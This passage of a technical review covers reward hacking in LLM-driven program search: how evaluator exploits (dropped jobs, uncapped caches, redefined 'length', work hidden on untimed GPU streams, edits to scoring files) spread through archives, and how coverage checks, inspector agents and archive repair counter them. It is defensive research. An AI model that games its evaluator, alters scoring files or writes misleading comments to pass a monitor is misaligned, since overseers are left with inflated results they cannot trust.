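To build the clean version of the prompt, the operator would replace each flawed example with an honest one of similar length and keep everything else the same, including the task description and the position of each example. Deleting the flawed examples would also shorten the prompt and move the other programs, and either change could affect the replies.

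The model would then answer each prompt ten times, giving 500 replies per version. If the exploit appeared more often with flawed examples than in the clean version, the examples would be the cause. The version with the lowered score would show how much of the effect depends on the exploit's high score. The flawed-parent version would measure inheritance from the parent alone.

Even a weak effect would be visible. If one in 8,000 candidates is an exploit, 500 clean prompts would produce 0.06 exploits on average. With an exploit in each prompt, a copying rate of 1% would produce five, and a rate of 10% would produce 50.

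Generating 2,000 replies would also use relatively few tokens by the standards of this research. OpenEvolve used about 33,000 tokens per candidate on transaction scheduling, and at that rate 2,000 replies would take about 66 million. Oved and colleagues used an average of 194 million for each set of 40 runs of one method on one task.

An arbitrary detail in the flawed examples, like the 61-second limit, could separate copying from inference. For instance, the examples could schedule two transactions per workload instead of one. Replies that schedule only one would then suggest inference.

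Single replies would measure the copying rate but not takeover, which also depends on selection over many steps. To measure takeover, the operator could start three groups of full runs from the same archive with one exploit in it. The first group would run normally. In the second, the exploit could be a parent but not an example, and in the third, it could be an example but not a parent. Each group of forty runs would use about 260 million tokens. If the exploit spread just as fast when it was barred from the examples, parents and selection would be enough to explain the archives that Oved and colleagues found.

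## Loss of variety, with and without an exploit

*Mode collapse*, the narrowing of new candidates to a few recurring forms or ideas, can happen without any scores or an exploit. Twenty near-identical programs in an archive therefore do not prove that an exploit has taken over.

### Narrowing without selection

*Mutation Without Variation* tested repeated LLM edits to a program in a search that accepted every valid edit. The prompt contained the current program, the rules of the programming language and one line asking for a changed version, with no scores or other programs. Each reply became the parent for the next step, and each chain ran for 300 steps. Neither selection nor archive examples could have caused any narrowing.

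The programs steered an agent around a grid. They were written in a small language with commands such as "turn left" and tests such as "is there a wall ahead?". The researchers reduced each program to a skeleton to separate changes in structure from changes in detail. For example, `IF(IS_WALL(FORWARD), TURN_LEFT, MOVE_FORWARD)` becomes `IF(PRED(DIR), ACTION, ACTION)`. A program that turns right at the wall instead of left has the same skeleton.

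They ran 150 chains with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, combining 50 wordings of the request with three starting programs. In 87% of the chains, the model produced fewer than 20 different skeletons, and the median was about ten. Classical random mutation, which replaces a random part of the program with randomly generated code, produced about 143 from the same starting programs. Most of the LLM's chains found new programs for the first 50 to 100 steps and then mainly returned to old ones. One chain spent most of its 300 steps alternating between two programs.

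The wording of the request explains part of this gap. "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" encourages the model to keep the program's structure, whereas random replacement often changes it. Over 30 repeats, that wording produced an average of 52 different programs but only 1.7 skeletons. "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications" produced 269 programs and 140 skeletons, about as many as random mutation. But most of the 50 wordings reduced variety, and wordings with similar meanings could give very different results.

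Variety also depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs, all sharing one skeleton, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301 programs with 225 skeletons. These comparisons are less certain because each model ran only once with each wording. All the chains used one small language, so the narrowing could be weaker or stronger in ordinary code.

Low sampling temperature can also cause repetition. In OPRO's temperature test, runs at 0 and 0.5 tended to get stuck on one instruction, and their accuracy stopped improving. If a reply repeats an instruction already on the list, the list stays the same and only the randomly chosen example problems differ in the next prompt, so the model is unlikely to write anything new. OPRO's prompts did include scored examples, but this stagnation did not depend on any known exploit.

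### Deleted code that returns

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, looked for repetition in complete searches that included scores and selection. Their dataset, EvoTrace, records 121 runs of 100 steps each on 16 tasks in mathematics and competitive programming. The runs used five models and four optimisers: OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, EvoX and GEPA, which guides its edits with written lessons from earlier attempts.

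In the median run, about 30% of the lines that edits added matched lines that an earlier edit in the same lineage had deleted. This share rose during 118 of the 121 runs, and a deleted line typically returned after five steps. In one search, an edit changed a setting called `cooling_rate` from 0.99992 to 0.99988. The old line returned four steps later, disappeared again, and then returned a second time.

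The 30% figure may overstate exact repetition. The main text describes these lines as identical to the deleted ones, but according to an appendix, the figure also includes lines that differ only in their numbers, as well as changes to comments or spacing. Restoring a line can also be sensible if the program got worse without it.

The repetition depends partly on whether the model writes edits or rewrites the whole program. On one task, Pelleriti and colleagues found that 20% of changed lines brought back a deleted line with different numbers when deepseek-reasoner wrote edits, compared with 2% when it rewrote the whole program.

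Most searches adjusted numbers more than they tried new ideas. Changing numerical settings was the most common of nine types of edit. Edits that replaced a core part of the algorithm were less common, but their odds of raising the score were 1.55 times as high.

The winning programs had short lineages, with a median of four steps back to the starting program in competitive programming and six in mathematics, so most of each run went into branches that did not lead to the winner. These short lineages are weak evidence of narrowing, because choosing parents at random would produce lineages of similar length. The median run found its best program around step 49 in competitive programming and step 75 in mathematics. If every parent were drawn at random from all earlier programs, the average lineage would be about 4.5 steps long at step 49 and 4.9 at step 75.

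### Replaying a saved prompt

EvoTrace stores each program's code, its evaluator and the exact prompt that produced it. A companion tool, EvoReplay, uses these records to repeat a single step of a search. The operator loads a program's saved prompt and can send it unchanged, alter part of its context, or send it to a different model. EvoReplay collects several replies and scores each one with the original evaluator. Comparing these scores with those from the unchanged prompt shows the effect of the change without repeating the rest of the search.

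Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs that had each set a new best score in their run and replayed the prompt behind each one ten times. Almost all of the replies ran, but hardly any reproduced the original program. Their median score was 0.76 of the original's.

They conclude that the same prompt can broadly reproduce the improvement with a different program. But the ratio compares total scores, not improvements over the parent. If the parent scored 95 and the original child 100, a reply that scored 76 would have a ratio of 0.76 despite being worse than the parent. In one of their examples, the replies reached 0.96 of the original child's score by reverting to the parent.

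The published replays did not include the missing comparison between clean and flawed archive examples, but EvoReplay could run it.

### Many molecules, one idea

Ran, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *An Important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers*, studied a loss of variety that is harder to see in the code than repeated lines and skeletons. They define a *principle* as the design idea that a family of candidates shares. In the scheduler example, "take the longest jobs first" is a principle, and programs that break ties in different ways are candidates within it.

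They describe the next candidate x as a draw from a mixture of principles:

q(x | H_t) = Σ_p q(x | p, H_t) × P(p | H_t)

H_t is the history of the search at step t, and P(p | H_t) is the probability that the next candidate uses principle p. In *principle-level collapse*, a few principles account for nearly all of this probability and their shares stop changing. The candidates can still vary, because many different candidates can use the same principle.

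These probabilities cannot be observed directly, so Ran and colleagues estimated them from the best candidates found so far. In their main task, the candidates were molecules, scored from 0 to 5 on five properties such as drug-likeness and ease of synthesis. They used the scaffold, the core of rings and links that remains when the side groups are removed, as a stand-in for the principle.

They measured variety with an *effective count*:

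N = exp(−Σ π_p ln π_p)

π_p is the share of candidates with scaffold p. If two scaffolds have 25 molecules each, N is 2. If one has 49 and the other has one, N is only 1.1, although a plain count would still give two.

A run received "strong support" for collapse if it met three conditions:

- Its best molecule scored below 4.3, while the best known molecule scored 4.699.
- The effective count among its top 50 molecules was 3 or less.
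- Its best score rose by no more than 0.01 after some point, with at least 30% of the budget left.

Runs below 4.3 with incomplete evidence for the other two conditions could receive "limited support".

The molecular comparison had 40 runs with a budget of 5,000 evaluations each. Evidence of collapse was strong in 23 runs and limited in 13, and collapse was not established in the other four. Most of the runs used ExLLM, an evolutionary optimiser that also records lessons from its search. Across its four main models, the average effective number of scaffolds fell from about 40 at the start to between 1.2 and 2.6 at the end.

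The exact counts depend on the cut-offs. For example, one run missed strong support because its effective count was 3.01. The best known molecule came from a set of 100 earlier ExLLM runs, so a single run would usually fall short of it, but it shows that the same method could find better molecules.

A search can narrow and still find good solutions. In a second task, the optimisers had to choose four dolphins from a network of 62 so that the average state of the four would best track that of the whole group. The searches narrowed here too, but each system's average result was within about 5% of the known optimum. Ran and colleagues therefore did not find collapse in any of the 25 runs.

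### What diversity measures miss

The molecules looked more varied than their scaffolds. A common measure compares the small chemical fragments in each pair of molecules and runs from 0 for identical fragments to 1 for none in common. For the four main ExLLM models, it fell from about 0.85 to between 0.46 and 0.59, which still suggests moderate variety. By then, though, the most common scaffold accounted for 66% to 94% of the top molecules. Two molecules with the same scaffold can have very different side groups, and the measure counts those differences as variety.

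Other measures have similar blind spots.

| Measure | What it compares | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unique candidates | Exact duplicates | With GPT-4o, 83% of molecules were unique, but the top ten in each run had a single scaffold |
| Difference between code files | Short sequences of code | GPU kernels from three models differed by 0.55 to 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, but at least 96% of the fastest ones used one approach |
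| Effective number of scaffolds | Molecular cores | One system ended with 31 on average, but in one run a single strategy produced 90% of late attempts |

PiEvo, the system in the last row, keeps an explicit list of principles. In this run, its instructions repeatedly specified large rings. These rings gave the molecules many different scaffolds, so the scaffold count made the search look varied even though it was based on one idea.

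A measure of variety has to track the differences that matter. For exploits, the most useful feature is often whether the program does the whole task. Twenty schedulers could differ in job order, number of machines and time limit, yet all use the same exploit of dropping jobs.

Saved lessons can also narrow a search. In another network task, ExLLM had to choose five of 217 nodes, which allows about 3.8 billion combinations. At the end of a run with DeepSeek V4 Flash, the saved lessons included a rule to choose only from a list of eight nodes, which would leave 56 combinations if followed. With GPT-5.4, they included a recommendation to keep node 143 in every set. No exploit was involved, but early successes had become rules for later candidates.

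### Whether adding diversity helped

Ran and colleagues tried several ways to make the molecular search more varied. They raised the sampling temperature to 1.3, had the model write one in ten candidates without parents, let it search the web, and combined two models. Across 65 runs with such changes, the evidence for collapse was still strong in 35, limited in 13, and insufficient to establish it in 17. They conclude that the benefits were "limited and inconsistent".

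The total mixes different models and optimisers. The next table compares each change with ordinary ExLLM runs on the same models.

| Change | Strong support without it | Strong support with it | Average best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten candidates without parents | 16 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 4.03 → 4.05 |
| Web search | 16 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 4.03 → 4.11 |
| Temperature of 1.3 | 13 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 4.05 → 4.09 |

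By this comparison, web search and a higher temperature helped more than the total suggests. But the best molecules improved only slightly, and with so few runs, some of the difference could be due to chance. At the higher temperature, the final effective count still averaged only 1.8. The model wrote more varied molecules, but selection kept those with the same few scaffolds.

Describing a better idea had a larger effect on some models. After 40% of the budget had been used, Ran and colleagues told the model the design principle behind the best known molecules, without showing it the molecules. DeepSeek V4 Flash's average best score rose from 4.00 to 4.70, and Claude Sonnet 5's from 3.98 to 4.49. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 did not improve. DeepSeek and Claude could therefore use a better principle that they had not found on their own.

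More variety does not repair a flawed evaluator either. Poudel and colleagues ran OpenEvolve four times to search for cache policies, using different diversity settings, including 9 to 12 islands and temperatures from 0.7 to 1.2. The evaluator still gave the highest score to the program that kept the whole cache. A more varied search may even find an exploit sooner, because it tries more kinds of program.

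### How narrowing and exploits reinforce each other

A narrow archive has fewer good candidates that could outrank a mild exploit. Suppose every scheduler in the invented archive takes jobs in order of arrival, and the best scores 59. A new program does the same but drops the last job. It finishes a minute earlier, scores 60 and goes to the top of the list. In a more varied archive, the longest-first scheduler with 62 points would have stayed ahead of it, so later prompts would still have shown a program that runs every job as the best.

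A strong exploit can remove the variety that remains, because a takeover pushes out every honest program, including those based on unusual ideas.

New ideas are especially likely to be lost because their first versions are often weak. Ran and colleagues tracked new approaches in searches for fast GPU kernels. The search usually produced dozens more kernels using a new approach if the first one beat the current best, but only a few more if it was slower. Approaches that started far behind were often abandoned.

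The approach used in the expert kernel appeared in 18 of these runs. It started slower than the current best in 16 of them, yet in 11 of the 18 it later produced the fastest kernel of the run. These figures are only correlations, but they suggest how an exploit could harm a search. By raising the best score, an exploit makes every new idea that doesn't use it start further behind. An idea that begins at 55 and could reach 62 has a fair chance against a best score of 59, but almost none against 94.

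Repetition may also bring an exploit back after an edit has removed it. If deleted lines often return within a few steps, the line that drops jobs could return too, even if no example in the archive contains it. EvoTrace did not track exploits separately, so this is only a possibility.

Narrowing can sometimes protect a search from exploits, because a model that keeps producing the same legitimate structure may never write an exploit that needs a different one. But some exploits need no new structure. Deleting a few characters was enough to turn the cache program into one, and a narrow search keeps making small edits of that kind.

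### Telling the two apart

An operator can distinguish ordinary mode collapse from an exploit by looking at the scores and running an independent test. The table shows two invented runs of the scheduler search, with times given to a tenth of a minute. The independent test uses 100 new jobs and gives no points to a scheduler that leaves any of them unfinished.

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Different programs among the top 20 | 20 | 20 |
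| Effective number of ideas among the top 20 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Best score, step 50 → step 100 | 59.4 → 61.7 | 59.4 → 94.0 |
| Largest rise in one step | 0.6 | 33.1 |
| Programs that share the top score | 2 | 17 |
| Same best programs on the independent test | 58.9 → 60.8 | 58.9 → 0 |

In each archive, 19 of the top 20 programs share one idea. In run A, that idea is to schedule the longest jobs first. Small changes to the programs still affect how long the schedule takes, so most scores differ slightly, and the gains carry over to new jobs.

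In run B, 19 programs drop jobs after a minute. Most of these programs finish when the longest job ends, whatever else their code does, so they get the same score. The 69 exploits at the top of the worst transaction-scheduling run that Oved and colleagues audited also had tied scores.

None of these signs is enough by itself to identify an exploit. A legitimate improvement can also cause a jump, as OPRO's sudden gains in accuracy show. Programs that don't use an exploit can tie at a natural limit, which is 62 points in the scheduler task. A mild exploit may cause neither a jump nor a tie, because a program that drops one job gains only a minute and other changes can still affect its score.

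The independent test is the strongest sign, but only if it does not share the evaluator's flaw. Testing on new jobs alone would not expose run B, because schedulers that dropped those jobs would again score well on the same stopwatch. On Cloudcast, Oved and colleagues found that re-running an exploit reproduced its false price, because the simulator still used network data the program supplied. They could detect the exploit only by comparing that data with the real network.

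Poudel and colleagues tested the evolved cache policies by restoring the size limit that the edit had removed. Two of them then scored 68.2 and 27.0, compared with 84.5 for the reference policy. Their apparent lead had come from keeping more of the cache than the task allowed.

A program can also do poorly on an independent test because it was tuned too closely to the public tests, without exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Pelleriti and colleagues re-scored programs from 30 competitive programming searches on the hidden tests used in the original contests. In nine searches, the public score rose while the hidden result got worse. Overly close tuning may explain some of these cases, but an operator would have to read the code to find out.

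Some runs will have both problems, and the order of events can help to separate them. If the effective number of ideas was close to 1 before the jump, mode collapse came before the exploit spread. If the archive held six ideas before the jump and only one soon afterwards, the exploit probably displaced the other five.

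## Checking candidates before admission and cleaning the archive afterwards

An *admission check* is a test, beyond the score, that a candidate must pass to enter the archive. An exploit that fails it never becomes a parent or an archive example. The checks that take the least compute test whether the candidate did the whole task.

### Counting the work

The invented scheduler evaluator also needs to count the finished jobs and reject any scheduler that finished fewer than 100. The real transaction-scheduling evaluator lacked such a rule, which Oved and colleagues call a coverage check. They note that storing one coverage number per candidate would have made all the re-runs in their audit unnecessary.

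Poudel and colleagues added a check on output length to their search for cache policies. Each policy must now return a list of exactly as many positions to keep as the budget allows, with no repeats and none outside the text. The evaluator treats a program that breaks this rule as invalid and gives it no quality score, so a policy can no longer score well by keeping the whole cache.

The candidate must not control what the check measures. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes how 11 mathematicians used AlphaEvolve over three months. One of them found that a program had defined its own list type and redefined "length". Any check that relied on that list's length would get whatever value the program's code returned.

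*CUDA-L1* (2025), which trains a model to write GPU kernels, reports a similar trick. Some code returned an object that looked like a finished result but postponed the calculation until after the clock stopped. Before stopping the clock, the evaluator now checks that the output is an ordinary array of numbers with allocated memory. In the scheduler task, the evaluator should likewise count the jobs that its own machines complete instead of trusting a total from the candidate.

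A check can reject a candidate outright or deduct points. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends giving code that fails basic safety and policy tests a score such as −10,000, so that AlphaEvolve ignores it. For correctness tests, it recommends partial credit, so a program that passes four out of five scores 0.8. It also suggests treating hard constraints as penalties that shrink as a candidate gets closer to a valid solution, which gives the search a direction.

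An exploit can still outscore honest solutions if the penalty for it is too small. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* warns that AlphaEvolve may ignore a constraint if breaking it adds more to the score than the penalty subtracts. Suppose the scheduler evaluator deducts half a point per unfinished job. The 94-point exploit falls to 46, below the best honest score of 62. But a scheduler could drop only the four longest jobs, which take six minutes each in this example. The remaining 128 machine-minutes of work could finish in 32 minutes, for a score of 68, or 66 after the penalty. The penalty has to exceed 1.5 points per job to bring this score below 62.

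An optimiser can keep incomplete programs for repair without presenting them as successes. In the search used by *Frontis-MA1* (2026), a system for machine-learning engineering, the model improves or combines only programs with a positive stored reward. It can build on the others only in a separate debugging step.

Google Cloud also lists five general defences.

| Defence | What it can stop |
|---|---|
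| Reject code that uses functions such as `eval`, `exec` or `inspect` | Running hidden code or examining the evaluator |
| Compare the code outside the editable block with the original | Changes to parts that should stay fixed |
| Run the program twice on the same input | Results that depend on luck |
| Look for runs that finish in microseconds | Hard-coded answers |
| Keep the scoring code in a file that the model cannot see | Code written to fit the details of the scoring |

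None of these would reliably stop the scheduler exploit. It is ordinary code in the part the model may edit, it runs for six minutes, and the model can write it without seeing how the evaluator works. Only a check that tests for all 100 jobs, as the task requires, would catch it.

### Limiting what the model may edit

In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three optimisers on ten problems in computer systems. They observed more frequent and subtler exploits when the model could rewrite the whole file than when it made limited edits. They do not give rates for the two methods, so the size of the difference is unknown.

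Two of their cases show how a rewrite can help an exploit. On PRISM, the task of placing language models on shared servers, a rewrite deleted the variable that held the memory limit, and the program caught the error and continued without a limit. On Cloudcast, the model was supposed to improve only the function that finds a route, but a rewrite left out some of the data and cut the cost by 90%. Restricting which code the model could edit could have stopped it from changing the memory limit or the code that sends the data.

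Their load-balancing case would be harder to prevent in this way. The program had to spread a language model's "experts", specialised parts of its network, across several GPUs. One candidate balanced the load well by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts, which a program can do entirely within the function it is supposed to write. Cheng and colleagues fixed the evaluator by requiring at least one copy of every expert, which is another coverage check.

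An edit limit also works only if the software enforces it. OpenEvolve uses markers in the code to show which block the model may change. Poudel and colleagues found that the version they used did not mention the markers in its default prompt and applied edits outside them. They proposed changing about ten lines of code to reject such edits and adding a sentence to the prompt to explain the rule.

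*Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a search that improves the software around an AI agent. The model may rewrite any part of that software, but not the files that score it. When the researchers removed the protection on those files in one test, the agent immediately targeted the evaluation file, and the run reported 100% on every measure.

Protection of this kind can greatly reduce exploits. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), securing the test environment cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%, with no loss of correctness. These figures imply a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%.

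Instructions had a smaller and less reliable effect in *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Adding a validation rule to the prompt lowered the average exploit rate from 60.2% to 54.0%. The rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8% for GPT-5.4. It rose from 51.1% to 59.4% for DeepSeek, but that rise is within the margin of error. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so comparing their figures does not show how much better protection works than instructions.

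Limited edits also have drawbacks. They leave an exploit in place if it lies outside the edited lines, and Pelleriti and colleagues found that deleted code returned more often with edits than with complete rewrites. Cheng and colleagues recommend starting with limited edits and allowing rewrites when the search needs more variety. They advise removing any code that does not need to evolve from the file before allowing rewrites.

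### A second agent that reads the code

Vesper adds a separate inspector agent, which reads the code of each candidate that passes the evaluator and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Vesper bars suspected exploits from the parent pool. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada tested Vesper on packing 26 circles into a square, where the score is the sum of the circles' radii.

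The experiment compared runs with and without the inspector, and with and without access to a database of past programs. Each setting had two runs of 40 million tokens. The inspector was always GPT-5.1-Codex-mini.

| Model writing the programs | Access to past programs | Candidates flagged | Best score with inspector | Best score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
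| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |

In Ishibashi and colleagues' table, the larger model's best score with the inspector is the same as without it in one setting and lower in the other, although they write that the inspector improved the model's results. Inspection also used part of the token budget. Without database access, the larger model produced 338 programs with the inspector and 452 without it.

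The last column leaves out scores above 3, which the researchers removed after the runs. Before this filtering, the larger model's runs had reported scores above ten billion. A limit on plausible scores was enough to recover the best packing from these runs, even though the exploits had remained eligible as parents. The scheduler task has a similar limit at 62 points. But a score limit would miss an exploit that raises the score only slightly, and many tasks have no known maximum.

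The paper gives no false-alarm or miss rates, so the flagged share may differ from the share of exploits. The zeros for GPT-5.1-Codex-mini could mean that it missed exploits, since it was inspecting programs it had written itself. However, its runs without an inspector also produced no impossible scores, so it probably wrote few extreme exploits.

Whether a barred candidate can still appear as an example depends on where the system applies the check. The paper's description of the inspector mentions only the parent pool, but its diagram shows only validated programs entering the database. If the software follows the diagram, later agents cannot read a barred program from the database. If an optimiser filtered parents but showed the model everything in its archive, the model could still imitate barred candidates.

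The flagged share more than doubled when the larger model could read past programs. Agents may have copied exploits the inspector had missed, or learned from the records how the scoring worked. They also spent fewer tokens on each program, about 70,500 instead of 118,800, which could have affected the result. With two runs per setting and no check on the flags, this only suggests that access to the archive increases exploits.

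An inspector should judge code by what it does, because its comments can be misleading. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) uses a judge prompt with instructions to give a score from 0 to 10 and not to rely on the program's own explanations. If an exploit passes once because of a comment such as "standard timeout for stalled jobs", the LLM optimiser may copy the comment along with the exploit.

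*EvilGenie* (2025) found language-model judges highly effective at detecting reward hacking in programming tasks. People checked the samples that the judges flagged, but the judges passed too many others to check them all, so the researchers assumed that these were honest. The study therefore gives better evidence about false alarms than about misses. Misses matter more for an archive, because the optimiser can copy one missed exploit many times.

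### Why catching 90% may not be enough

In the base takeover model, flawed entries multiply by 1.32 per step and fill a list of 20 in 11 steps. Suppose a detector has an independent 90% chance of catching each new copy. Only a tenth of the copies then enter the list, so the growth factor falls to 1 + 0.1 × 0.32 = 1.032, and the exploit needs about 95 steps, or 760 evaluations, to fill the list.

OPRO runs for 200 steps by default, so the exploit would still take over before the halfway point. To delay takeover beyond the end of the run, the detector would have to catch a little over 95% of copies.

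The detector also makes the first copy of an exploit less likely to enter the archive. If the model writes the exploit once in 1,000 attempts without seeing an example, a run of 1,600 candidates has an 80% chance of producing at least one copy. If the detector misses a tenth of copies, the chance that at least one enters the archive is 15%.

But the detector's errors on copies of the same exploit are unlikely to be independent. If the first copy passed because the evaluator never counts jobs, or because the inspector mistook the dropping rule for an ordinary time limit, the next copy will probably pass for the same reason. A fixed test will give the same wrong answer every time.

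A detector's average catch rate on new exploits is a poor guide to how well it will stop copies of an exploit already in the archive. For example, if ten kinds of exploit are equally common, a detector that catches 99% of nine kinds but only 9% of the tenth catches 90% overall. However, 91% of the exploits it misses belong to the tenth kind, so the next copy of an admitted exploit has an 83% chance of passing too.

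| Share of copies that pass | Growth factor | Steps to fill the list |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.32 | 11 |
| 91% (the tenth kind) | 1.29 | 12 |
| 50% | 1.16 | 21 |
| 10% | 1.032 | About 95 |

During early training in *CUDA-L1*, the evaluator repeatedly missed one exploit. It timed only the work on the main CUDA stream, a queue of operations for the GPU, and 82 of 250 programs avoided being timed by moving work to other streams. The researchers concluded that changing the prompt was not enough, so they made the timer wait for every stream to finish.

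Shared errors can also make repair easier, because one new rule may catch every copy. CUDA-L1 keeps a database of known exploits and adds each new kind it detects. When a program makes a large gain, a checking model reads its code alongside the three most similar cases in the database. This check targets repeated exploits, but the paper does not measure the database's effect separately.

Using several checks helps most when they fail for different reasons. A count of finished jobs does not depend on how the code looks, and an inspector may notice a trick that does not change the count. Having the same inspector reread the code adds much less.

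### The cost of rejecting honest ideas

Exploits are rare at first, so most alarms may be false. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is an exploit, and the detector catches 90% of exploits but wrongly flags 5% of honest programs. Among 1,000 candidates, it then flags about 50 honest programs and at most one exploit. Losing a random 5% of honest candidates would hardly slow the search, but false alarms are unlikely to be random. A program based on a new idea may look suspicious because it differs from the others.

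Even an exact rule can exclude a good design. Poudel and colleagues require policies that choose single tokens to return exactly the permitted number. Their own best policy, FRC, keeps whole chunks of 20 tokens. When it has to discard 88% of a 4,096-token cache, the limit is 491 tokens, but whole chunks add up to 480 or 500, so the exact rule would reject FRC.

They therefore require chunk-based policies only to return a non-empty list of valid positions, with no repeats and the same number of positions for each text in a batch. A program that keeps the whole cache could meet these conditions, so the limit depends on the code that selects the chunks. Allowing at most one extra chunk would leave room for rounding and still reject such a program.

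Noisy tests can also be too strict. GEPA first tries each new program on a small sample and runs the full test only if the score improves. On a network task with slightly random scores, Cheng and colleagues found that GEPA rejected 89% to 97% of proposals. With GPT-5, its final score was 68.97, the same as the human-designed algorithm's, while OpenEvolve averaged 92.24. The optimisers differ in other ways, so these rejections may not explain the whole gap, but Cheng and colleagues warn that noise in the small comparisons can make GEPA reject valid programs.

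A good idea may also start out worse than the current best. In the same study, ShinkaEvolve found a zigzag pattern for placing experts on GPUs that sometimes made the balance worse at first. Later programs used the pattern at several stages, and the final one matched the existing software's balance while running 13 times as fast. An admission check should therefore reject invalid candidates but admit valid ones that haven't yet improved the score.

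The operator can hold a suspicious candidate outside the archive for a slower test instead of rejecting it. *CUDA-L1* measures a kernel again on a second GPU if its speed-up exceeds 3 or is more than twice the previous maximum, and accepts the result if the two measurements differ by less than 10%. This catches random timing errors without automatically rejecting real speed-ups. It would not expose a kernel that runs work on an untimed stream, because that exploit would succeed on both GPUs.

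### Repairing the archive

Poudel and colleagues became suspicious when programs from two of their four searches scored 95.6, nearly the same as the full cache's 95.7, despite supposedly discarding 88% of the cache. They found the exploit only when they checked which positions were kept and saw that the programs had discarded nothing.

The operator should then stop the search and save a complete copy of the archive, including the prompts, the model's replies and the links between parent and child programs. If the search continues, more exploits may enter the archive and replace the remaining legitimate programs, especially in a system like OpenEvolve that deletes the lowest scorers first.

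The evaluator needs to be fixed before the archive is cleaned. If an operator removed 19 of 20 flawed entries but left the evaluator unchanged, copies of the remaining one could fill the archive again in 11 steps. Poudel and colleagues added their length check to every stage of testing. A sensible way to test such a fix is to run the new evaluator on the known exploit, which should fail, and on legitimate programs with different designs, which should pass.

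Every stored candidate then needs a new score. Mixing old and new scores would leave the exploits ranked highest, because their scores came from the flawed evaluator. Re-running the original code may not be enough, because some exploits, like the false prices on Cloudcast, produce the same false result.

Some flawed programs may be worth repairing. Poudel and colleagues restored the size limit in two of them. One then scored 68.2, close to the 69.2 of ChunkKV, an established hand-designed method. That program still contained a reasonable policy, which an operator might want to keep. The other scored only 27.0 and had little value without the exploit.

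Re-scoring can take little compute if the aim is only to find the best result that doesn't exploit the evaluator, as in the audit by Oved and colleagues. Cleaning an archive takes more, because a lower-scoring exploit could still become a parent or an example in the prompt.

To find where the exploit came from and how it spread, the operator can start from the earliest flawed program and trace its descendants. But an edit may have removed the exploit from some descendants, and the LLM may have copied it from archive examples into unrelated programs. The operator should therefore test every program for the exploit's behaviour instead of deleting one whole lineage. Saved summaries and lessons need checking too, because they can still contain advice to use the exploit after the flawed programs are deleted.

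A repair may need to recover a good program that an exploit displaced. In another search by Poudel and colleagues, the best program at iteration 1,073 of 1,500 did not exploit the evaluator. It combined the same three signals as FRC and scored 90.7, compared with about 91.2 for FRC. At iteration 1,264, an exploit that scored 95.6 took its place, and the search did not keep the earlier program.

Poudel and colleagues describe this exploit as structurally different from the first. It changed code outside the markers, which the model was not supposed to touch, but it removed the same few characters, and in both cases the evaluator had failed to check the length of the output. The search had admitted only about 12% of the model's replies, but this strict quality threshold did not help against a program with an inflated score.

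Poudel and colleagues could still report the program from iteration 1,073 because a record of it survived outside the set of programs the search was still using. The result comes from a single completed run, so they treat it as suggestive evidence that such a search can reach FRC's design.

An operator can remove the flawed entries from the current archive or restore an earlier copy. In the base takeover model, the list has about 17 honest entries at step 4 but four at step 10. Restoring the step 4 copy recovers more variety than removing the flawed entries at step 10, but it loses any honest programs added in between. The operator can combine the two by starting from the earlier copy and adding later programs that pass the new evaluator.

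Neither method works if every program in the only surviving archive is an exploit. In the three transaction-scheduling runs that Oved and colleagues dropped from their audited comparison, removing the exploits would have left none of the top programs to restore.

A separate log of all candidates would prevent this. In the base model, a fifth of new candidates are still honest after the takeover, so the log would gain about 300 honest candidates over the remaining 189 steps of an OPRO run. Without such a log or an earlier copy, the operator has to start over from the starting program.

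The restarted search should be small at first, because the fix may contain another loophole. Participants in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* often ran a short exploratory search, watched it and restarted a modified version before committing to several days of computing. Their software included an agent that checked each setup for known kinds of exploit before launch. It caught common ones, but new exploits often still appeared during the search. Users also asked for better version control and an easier way to restore earlier setups.

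### Whether to show the model removed exploits

After a repair, the operator could leave the removed exploit out of future prompts or show it as a bad example:

```
scheduler: use four machines; take the longest jobs first;
           drop any job still waiting after one minute
status: INVALID, only 4 of 100 jobs finished
```

The label gives the model a reason to avoid the dropping rule, but the example puts the code back into the prompt and reveals what the evaluator once failed to check. A model might copy the rule despite the label or look for a version that the new check misses, such as a scheduler that marks jobs as finished without running them.

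Cheng and colleagues found that repairing failed programs could help the search. In one case, repair turned a program that had timed out after 600 seconds into one that ran in 2.6 seconds and was the best of its run. That program had a legitimate idea with a fixable fault. The experiments do not settle the question for exploits, because an exploit may contain nothing useful apart from its way of raising the score.

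*CUDA-L1* does not test this either. It stores known exploits and gives them to the checking model, but does not describe showing them to the model that writes the kernels. It also trains the kernel-writing model's weights, so its results would not directly carry over to a search with a fixed model.

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) ran a closer test in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They had models propose strategies under simulated regulations, including 32 based on real rules whose loopholes were later closed. Whenever a strategy exploited a loophole, they wrote a rule closing it and added that rule to the next prompt. As these rules accumulated, a fixed Qwen3 model found 42.8% of the known loopholes, compared with 53.8% when it produced the same number of strategies in a single round without the added rules.

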